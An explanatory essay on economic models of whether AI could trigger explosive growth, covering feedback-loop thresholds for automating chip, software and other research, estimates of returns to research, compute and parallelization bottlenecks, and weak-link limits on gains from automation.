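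Only the products matter, so a strong response in one field can make up for a weak response in the other. If software has a β of 1 and a spillover from chips of 0.6, a 1 per cent improvement in chips makes software only 0.6 per cent better. But if chips have a β of 0.2 and a spillover from software of 0.5, that 0.6 per cent makes chips another 1.5 per cent better, and growth explodes. If either spillover is zero, there is no loop, however large the other is.

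With more fields, an improvement in one can feed back to it by many routes, and Davidson and colleagues collect all the links in a matrix. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, each entry is the percentage by which the yearly additions to one quantity rise when another quantity is 1 per cent higher. Growth explodes if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. If it is 1.2 and the quantities rise in the proportions the loops produce, the yearly additions to each quantity rise by 1.2 times the percentage that the quantity itself does. The additions then grow faster than the stocks they add to, so growth accelerates.

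### From two fields to the whole economy

Davidson and colleagues apply the model to AI using four sectors, which are software research, chip research, all other research, and the production of goods and services. AI can do some of the work in each. The total amount of AI work depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much the economy spends on chips. A 1 per cent rise in any one of these increases the amount of AI work by 1 per cent.

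Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how much additional AI work results from an initial 1 per cent increase. In the table, f_S, f_C, f_O and f_P are the fractions of people's work that AI takes over in software research, chip research, other research and production. The returns to research are r_S for software, r_C for chips and r for everything else, and w is the labour share.

| Sector | Effect of 1% more AI work | Further AI work (%) |
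|---|---|---|
| Software research | Effort rises by f_S %, so software eventually improves by r_S × f_S % | r_S × f_S |
| Chip research | Effort rises by f_C %, so chips eventually improve by r_C × f_C % | r_C × f_C |
| Other research | TFP eventually rises by r × f_O % and output by r × f_O / w %, which pays for more chips | r × f_O / w |
| Production | Output rises by f_P % once firms have added other machines to match, which pays for more chips | f_P |

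Growth explodes when the last column adds up to more than 1:

r_S × f_S + r_C × f_C + (r/w) × f_O + f_P > 1

The software and chip terms form the technological feedback loop, and the other two form the economic feedback loop, which runs through output. Without software and chips, the condition is the same as in the one-technology model. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the condition in terms of money. Growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

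For chips, Davidson and colleagues use returns of about 5, from the transistor data of Bloom and his coauthors. For other research, they get 0.53 by dividing the familiar 0.32 by a labour share of 0.6. Software gets a value of 1, based on the fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given performance, which has been about two thirds a year since 2012. Estimates for software vary widely on both sides of 1. With these numbers, the condition becomes

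1 × f_S + 5 × f_C + 0.53 × f_O + 1 × f_P > 1

### How much automation is enough

The coefficients add up to 7.53, so if AI takes over the same fraction of work everywhere, growth explodes once that fraction exceeds 1/7.53, or about 13 per cent. The same method gives the other thresholds.

| Where AI takes over work | Fraction needed |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research equally | 17% |
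| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% |
| Other research only | Even 100% is not enough |

Automating all software research and nothing else only just brings the economy to the threshold. Any automation elsewhere, or a slightly higher value of r_S, would push it above the threshold.

Chip research has by far the largest coefficient. The column describes automating a task in chip research as about ten times as powerful as automating one in production, but the ratio in the paper's numbers is five. The ratio is close to ten only when chip research is compared with other research.

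Growth also rises steeply before automation reaches the threshold. According to the column, automating about 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. If the human workforce grows at the same steady rate in every sector, the condition implies that automating 10 per cent would raise long-run growth about 3.6-fold, and 12 per cent about ninefold. An error of a few percentage points in f could therefore greatly change a growth forecast, and the available measures of automation are far less precise than that.

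These thresholds are low because Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks to one. Suppose AI does 20 per cent of chip research and nothing else. If AI work becomes a thousand times as abundant, research effort rises by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about 4. With returns of 5, chips eventually become 4^5, or about a thousand, times as good, which is just enough to increase AI work another thousandfold. But this requires laboratories to become four times as productive while people still do 80 per cent of the work by the old methods.

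The column acknowledges that setting the elasticity to one rules out bottlenecks of this kind, which its authors believe are important. They also find that growth can still explode with a lower elasticity if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

### Are returns in chip research really five?

The history of chip design is a reason to doubt the 20 per cent threshold. Better computers have long improved the tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues note, and engineers stopped drawing most circuits by hand decades ago. If automating a fifth of chip research is enough for an explosion, progress in chips should perhaps have accelerated already. Instead, progress stayed at about 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold.

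The coefficient may therefore be too high. Bloom and his coauthors measured research effort as spending adjusted for wages, and found that it rose by about 7 per cent a year. Suppose a fifth of that spending went on computers, and each dollar bought 35 per cent more computing every year. Research effort would then have grown by 7 + 0.2 × 35 = 14 per cent a year, and the returns would be 35/14, or 2.5, instead of 5. With returns of 2.5, the threshold for an explosion rises to 40 per cent of chip research. Automating a fifth falls well short of that, which is consistent with the historical record. The fifth that computers already do would count towards the 40 per cent. The share of one fifth is only an illustration, but any share above zero lowers the estimate of returns.

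Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adjusts the same estimate for other reasons. It is a rough research note that draws on early work by Halperin and Houlden. The note starts from returns of about 5 to all the inputs to chip research, including equipment. If researchers' thinking accounts for 60 per cent of those inputs, the returns to that thinking are about 3. The note doubles this to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies of them. It then lowers the figure to 4 because returns fall as researchers use up the easy ideas, and lowers it again, by an unspecified amount, because experts think current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

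The doubling is the least certain of these steps because it depends on how much better an AI system gets at research when it has more computing power. If returns to chip research are lower and the other coefficients stay the same, the thresholds rise as follows.

| Returns to chip research | All sectors equally | Software and chip research equally | Chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
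| 4 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |

Even if returns to chip research are only 1, the threshold for automation across the whole economy is 28 per cent. The prediction that partial automation could be enough for an explosion depends much more on the elasticity of one than on the exact returns to chip research.

Forethought also estimates how likely each loop is to accelerate once AI does all the relevant work, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. The probability is about 65 per cent for better chip designs alone and 80 per cent if robots also build the chip factories. If software improves as well, these rise to about 75 and 90 per cent. The factory loop has the highest probabilities because robots can multiply even without new ideas, which is also why production has a coefficient of 1 in the condition above.

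The loops are also likely to succeed or fail together. Both chip loops are weaker if extra computing does little for an AI system's intelligence, and all the loops are weaker if extra intelligence does little for research. No loop can accelerate forever, because returns eventually fall below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits. The condition cannot show when that would happen, because its coefficients are fixed.

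### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how quickly growth would accelerate, starting from recent trends in AI progress. In their best-known case, AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in every other sector. The left-hand side of the condition is then

1 + 0.05 × (5 + 0.53 + 1) = 1.33

and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within about six years.

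With 15 per cent automation in every sector, the singularity takes 16 years to arrive, and with 20 per cent it takes 9. The paper's text swaps the two times, but a figure caption gives them in this order, which is the only one that fits the model because more automation can't delay a singularity.

The six-year case is faster than the case with 20 per cent automation everywhere, although the left-hand side of its condition is lower (1.33 compared with 1.51). The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed also depends on the starting point. If the computing needed for a given performance falls by two thirds a year, software efficiency triples every year. In the six-year case, AI does all the research in this fast-moving field, so the slow growth of the human workforce no longer limits software progress.

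The six years start when AI suddenly takes over all of this work, so the result is not a forecast of a singularity in the early 2030s. If AI took over the tasks gradually, growth would accelerate gradually too. Davidson and colleagues count the singularity as reached once growth exceeds 200 per cent a year (a tripling every year), so nothing has to become infinite.

The simulated economy also invests at rates that Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. At lower rates, it would add chips more slowly, and the singularity would come later.

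The result also depends on the assumed returns to research, which are estimated from past research by people. If the returns to software research were below 0.67 instead of 1, the left-hand side would fall below 1, and the same amount of automation would never produce an explosion. Research by AI could have higher or lower returns than research by people, and there is no long record of it from which to estimate them.

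The column describes the low thresholds as "a statement about possibility", and the same caution applies to the simulation. The simulation shows that growth could rise from today's rate to an extreme one within a few years if AI took over the right tasks and nothing else held the economy back. According to the column, output may take many decades to diverge if the feedback loops are only slightly stronger than the threshold.

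### Fast loops and slow loops

The feedback loop through chip research may be the strongest, but it is slow. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved AI system in the next round of research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. If it takes three years to get from a research result to a data centre full of new chips, only two rounds of chip improvement fit into six years.

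Ord's argument about generation times therefore applies especially strongly to chips. AI might shorten chip design to days, but growth through this loop could not accelerate without limit unless factories and power stations also took less and less time to build.

The economic loop already seems to be working quickly. The world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to the column. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can operate inside a single company without visibly affecting GDP. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

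But the present pace of investment doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Output grows by a few per cent a year, so spending on chips can double every year only by taking a larger share of output. At that pace, a share that started at 1 per cent would pass 100 per cent in less than seven years. Once the share stops rising, spending on chips can grow only as fast as output, as Davidson and colleagues' condition assumes.

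Outsiders also lack the data to test the economic loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues derive a version of the condition that includes data as well as chips. To use it, economists would need to know five more elasticities:

- how much output rises with better AI
- how much AI improves with more computing for training
- how much AI improves with more data
- how much faster algorithms improve with more computing for experiments
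- how much faster algorithms improve with more computing to run AI researchers

If, for example, a 1 per cent gain in AI capability raised output by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more training computing and data raised capability by 0.6 per cent, each initial 1 per cent gain in capability would lead to a further 0.3 per cent through this route. That would not be enough to produce an explosion without the other loops. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the economic loops when they put numbers into their model, partly because they expect the larger loops to be slower.

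They also question whether better software helps every sector equally. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, software that is 1 per cent more efficient provides 1 per cent more AI work in every sector. But AI systems might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at running a factory or testing a new drug. Software could then improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy changed much less.

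### More AI workers at the same time

In Davidson and colleagues' model, better software lets the same chips run more AI workers but doesn't make each worker more capable. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion and regards it as a lower bound, because AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent.

It is a lower bound only if research can absorb all the extra workers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) doubts that it can. Standard growth models include a parallelization penalty but keep it constant, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage whether a field has a hundred researchers or a hundred billion. In these models, technology could advance at any speed, given enough researchers.

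Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it, because people have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. A simulator good enough to test many changes at once would help, but someone would have to develop it first.

Trammell therefore adds a "parallelization technology" to the model. It consists of the tools and methods that allow researchers to divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast those means improve:

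| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research inputs | Growth explodes as in the standard models |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than technology in general | Growth explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster than today but does not keep accelerating |

Past data can't show which of these cases applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so the estimates that Davidson and colleagues use contain little evidence about the other limit. AI researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records immediately. That could bring a large one-time gain, though a field could still use only a finite number of AI researchers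 at once. But copies of one system tend to have the same biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would.

Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Researchers could then find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and test whether better coordination tools change it. In the earlier example, where AI does a fifth of chip research, a thousandfold increase in AI work raised research effort fourfold and eventually made chips a thousand times as good. If laboratories could use only a twofold increase in research effort, chips would become 32 times as good, and the loop would fade instead of sustaining itself.

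## Whether AI research can speed itself up

The software feedback loop may be the fastest of these loops, because it needs no new chips. Researchers who study it hold computing power fixed and ask whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion.

### Doublings that get shorter or longer

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with a small example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, who together write two papers a month. The next doubling takes more than two papers because the easy ideas are gone. Progress speeds up only if it takes fewer than four, since the two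 researchers would then finish in less than two months.

| Papers needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of successive doublings (months) | r |
|---|---|---|
| × 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 0.63 |
| × 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| × 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.71 |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The last column gives the returns to research, r, which is now the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

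Progress that slows down can still be fast for a while. Suppose AI takes over all research and software doubles within the first month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the last, and the fifth doubling takes less than five days.

A first doubling within a month or two is itself a guess. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months and expects a much larger research workforce to shorten that time. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least a million top researchers if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems.

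### Estimates of the returns

As with chips, researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the number of researchers. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing to reach the same level of performance. For algorithms of all kinds, for example, Forethought divides a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of 4, though Forethought advises readers not to rely on it.

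Estimates for particular fields are mostly lower. The table combines figures from Forethought with others collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision, newer estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
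| Computer vision, older estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Data needed for learning by trial and error | 1.6 | – |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |

The chess figure, from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, is the only central estimate below 1, and chess programs have little in common with today's AI systems. The estimate for language models matters most, and it is the only one whose whole range lies above 1. Ho and Whitfill give this estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but they warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise.

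Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

Forethought makes three adjustments to the historical figures. It allows up to a doubling because different kinds of software improvement multiply one another, and up to another doubling because efficiency doesn't capture entirely new abilities. This gives an r of 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and researchers in this scenario would not. All three are judgements, and together they are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1.

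### Researchers who share the same chips

The last adjustment matters because AI research needs a lot of computing for experiments. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of its models, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million AI researchers have to share them to test their ideas.

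As with research on chips, leaving out an input makes the estimate of r too high. Suppose software efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles. If researchers are the only input counted, r is 1.6. But if experimental computing makes up half of research effort and grows 3.3-fold a year, r falls to 1.2. With chips fixed, only the researchers' half of the effort can grow, so a 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further improvement of 0.6 per cent, and progress slows.

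The answer changes again if better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Forethought gives the example of algorithms so efficient that a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Both halves of research effort then grow as software improves, so the further improvement rises back to 1.2 per cent and progress accelerates.

These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of one between researchers and experimental computing. If the elasticity is lower, a given amount of computing limits what extra researchers can achieve. The table gives this limit when the two inputs start with equal weight.

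| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the elasticity of 0.83 and finds that research could become at most about 30 times as fast. This limit would prevent progress from accelerating indefinitely, but progress could still become much faster than it is today. If efficiency now triples every year, research 30 times as fast would triple it about every 12 days.

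Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two were poor substitutes, the companies should have spent a growing share of their research budgets on people. They did not, which points to an elasticity of about 2.6, high enough that a shortage of computing would not limit how far AI research can speed itself up.

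Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing with a count of experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones. New ideas may need testing at that size, and such experiments had become more expensive as the best models grew. With this measure, the elasticity came out at about zero. At that value, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second result rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research computing to training computing for only one company in one year, and assumed it was the same at every company in every year. That assumption makes the number of large experiments almost constant. Both also contributed to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

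The disagreement is therefore partly about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing. If experiments of that size are usually enough, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the computing needed for one at full size. AI researchers could also check designs more carefully before running them and stop each experiment as soon as the answer was clear. But predicting how well a known method will perform at a larger size is easier than predicting whether a new method will work there.

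### Improvements that need large models

In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a related problem, which is that most of the efficiency gains in language models depend on scale. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest models. The innovations they studied made models 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. As Tadepalli explains, a factor of 2,700 comes from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining factor of 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year, applies at every scale.

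Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of this. In it, a model's capability is its training computing, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency, A. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, while doubling both raises capability to 40,000. In this case, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could keep discovering better algorithms without making their models more capable.

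But the historical pattern may partly reflect what laboratories were looking for. They expected more computing power every year, so they had good reason to develop algorithms for large models. Researchers who knew their computing power would stay fixed might instead look for ways to use it better, as university laboratories often do. Gundlach and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence that past efficiency gains are a poor guide to research with fixed computing power, but weaker evidence that such research would fail.

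### Three numbers that must multiply to more than one

Cunningham and colleagues look for a condition that doesn't require knowing exactly how researchers, AI systems and experiments combine. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that puts AI models on a single scale by combining their results on many tests. The loop then has three steps:

1. **Research to algorithms.** If research effort rises by 1 per cent, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by about 1 per cent. They get this from growth rates, since both have roughly tripled each year.
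2. **Algorithms to capability.** If efficiency rises by 1 per cent, the index rises by about 0.065 points. They infer this from how the index rises with training computing, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing.
3. **Capability to research.** If the index rises by one point, research effort rises by some percentage that nobody has measured.

Expressed as elasticities, the first two values are 1 and 6.5. The second looks large only because of the units of the index, and a different scale would produce an offsetting change in the third value. Progress keeps itself accelerating if the product of all three exceeds 1, so the third value must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

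Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this measure, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual gain by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, spread evenly over those 16 points, is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point.

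At 9 per cent, one extra point on the index eventually leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 including the original point. The feedback more than doubles the effect of any improvement from outside the loop, such as a larger training run. But without more improvements from outside, progress would slow.

### How firm is the threshold?

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The staff's work is also only one input to research. If the true gain was twofold, the result is 4 per cent per point.

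But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average gain per point is still 9 per cent, but the gain for each of the last 4 points is 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

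The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list differ widely. Some estimates cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The table uses their assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | What it covers | Return to research | Gain needed per point (%, continuously compounded) |
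|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 | 42 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 | 18 |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15 |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 1.1 | 13 |
| 10-fold | All of training | 2.1 | 7 |

In the last row the threshold is below 9 per cent, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. This result is uncertain because research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the estimated return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

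The missing value can also be estimated without relying on what staff say about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite older research which implies that one more point on the index is worth as much as running roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies of an AI system. The effect of one more point on research is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If the figure is 30 per cent, laboratories would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. Even the entire budget would fall just short if it is 15 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share.

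In a research note for METR, two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains from the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they rely on the same calculation, so their statement is not independent evidence.

### More tasks or cheaper work

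Tadepalli objects to treating all research as a single quantity, because that would imply that enough copies of a weak AI system could do anything a strong one could. It would also imply that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading AI researcher.

Tadepalli's model instead distinguishes between AI learning to do a larger share of research tasks and AI doing more work per unit of computing on the tasks it already performs. Each kind of progress has its own return, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips are spread over more work, leaving less AI labour for each task.

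Tadepalli combines four estimates to get efficiency growth of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. The number of researchers at leading laboratories has grown by 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing efficiency growth by researcher growth gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold.

The return for new tasks is harder to measure. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's 96 tasks to calculate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, the return is 3.45.

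Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this figure depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a more informative result. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove more uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs together.

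The high return for new tasks is open to some doubt. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days implies that AI takes over more than 90 per cent of the remaining human work within a year. Anthropic's figures imply a much slower change, since Claude took over about a quarter of the company's research in six months and still worked under supervision. Using this slower rate with Tadepalli's other values cuts the return from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is below the threshold.

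This comparison is rough, because a company may be slow to hand over work that its AI can already do, but it suggests that the range of tasks AI can do could limit the loop as much as efficiency does. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Including it would make both conditions harder to meet.

### Acceleration that runs out

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which could lead to "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The run still needs 50.5 per cent of the original computing, and further work on the same process can save almost nothing. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, if a program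 uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. People need about $2,500 worth of work to make training 1 per cent faster. The agents found their first improvements for much less, but they had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. One small task can't show how AI would perform across a whole laboratory, but it does show that a good early result can be a poor guide to the value of much larger spending.

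Long training runs could also keep Ord's generation time, the length of each cycle, from falling quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the longest runs can last three months or more. Forethought replies that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Developers could also keep improving an existing model without retraining it from the start.

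### Better at AI research than at other work

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that better software helps every sector equally. They base this doubt on a distinction between narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to continue.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each improvement in algorithms adds to them, and on whether that amount shrinks. Suppose AI research is accelerating, so that each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by 0.2 per cent. If each 1 per cent rise also reduces the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by 0.1 per cent.

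Training data are one reason to expect such a gap. Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so AI systems can get around this by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed. Many improvements to algorithms are also quick to test. In fields such as biology, feedback from the real world can be slow, expensive or unclear.

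The gap between narrow and broad capabilities might not last. An AI system working only to improve its test scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost every kind of work. But Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect breakthroughs in mathematics and software while progress remains slow in fields where results are harder to test.

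## Tasks that machines cannot yet do

If AI becomes extremely good at mathematics and software but improves slowly at other work, the economy will have an enormous supply of mathematics and software and about as much of everything else as before. Economists call the tasks that stay scarce weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Michael Kremer, whose population model was described earlier, developed one version of this idea, the O-ring theory, in 1993. It is named, as Conversable Economist recounts, after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

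### What unlimited software would add

Economists usually describe weak links with the constant-elasticity production function. Take an economy with two kinds of task, and set today's output and today's amount of each task to 1. Output is then

Y = [s × x₁^(−(1 − σ)/σ) + (1 − s) × x₂^(−(1 − σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two kinds of task, s is the first kind's share of total cost, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

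Y = 1 / (s/x₁ + (1 − s)/x₂)

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP. If software is unlimited, x₁ is infinite and the term s/x₁ falls to zero. If the supply of everything else stays the same, output rises to 1/0.98, a gain of 2 per cent. Doubling the amount of software would bring half of that gain.

For any σ below one, making the first kind of task unlimited multiplies output by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

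| Elasticity σ | Software (2% of costs) | A third of all tasks | Half of all tasks | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 1.01 | × 1.19 | × 1.35 | × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | × 1.02 | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 20 |
| 0.8 | × 1.08 | × 5.1 | × 16 | × 160,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The columns measure tasks by their share of cost. The second row also applies to the earlier ten-week project, which became five times as fast when code could be written instantly.

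Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. They assume this work accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, an unlimited supply of cognitive work would raise GDP by about 19 per cent (their paper gives 18). Conversable Economist reports the same 19 per cent from a later article by Charles Jones, but in that article half of all inputs are taken over by AI. With that larger share, the formula gives 19 per cent if σ is 0.2.

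These gains are small partly because the formula holds the inputs to the other tasks fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could move to other tasks. In the extreme case, everything the economy used for the automated tasks moves to the remaining ones and is just as productive there. The exponent then becomes −1/(1 − σ), and the gain from automating a third of the economy is 78 per cent instead of 19. Most accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so the gain would start near 19 per cent and rise as people retrained.

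Weak links also make losses much larger than gains. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software adds 2 per cent to output, but losing 99 per cent of existing software would cut output by two thirds. Jones warns that AI could therefore do harm faster than it does good, for example if someone used it to hack the financial system.

### How well tasks substitute for one another

Everything in the table depends on σ, which economists have not measured directly for tasks. They do have many estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues, who found an average of 0.3, and a study by Oberfield and Raval, who found values of 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, firms can use more machines for the tasks machines already do, and they can also give machines tasks that workers used to do. The second response makes capital and labour look more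 substitutable than the tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as upper limits on σ and set it at 0.3.

Most such estimates come from modest changes in wages and prices, so they may not hold in a world with unlimited AI. Computing is a better test because its quantity has changed far more. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share of income should have grown enormously. Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. In their model, the share rises when computers take over new tasks and falls when computers only become cheaper at the tasks they already do.

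The same thing can happen within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones pointed out in a May 2026 talk that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so faster scan-reading can make the rest of their work more valuable. An AI that did the whole job would instead lower their pay.

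### Automation and growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much of past growth came from automation. The latest detailed figures given here come from the full version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, in which they warn that the numbers may change.

In one model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Firms switch to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving quickly and people do not. For example, a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than one in 1950.

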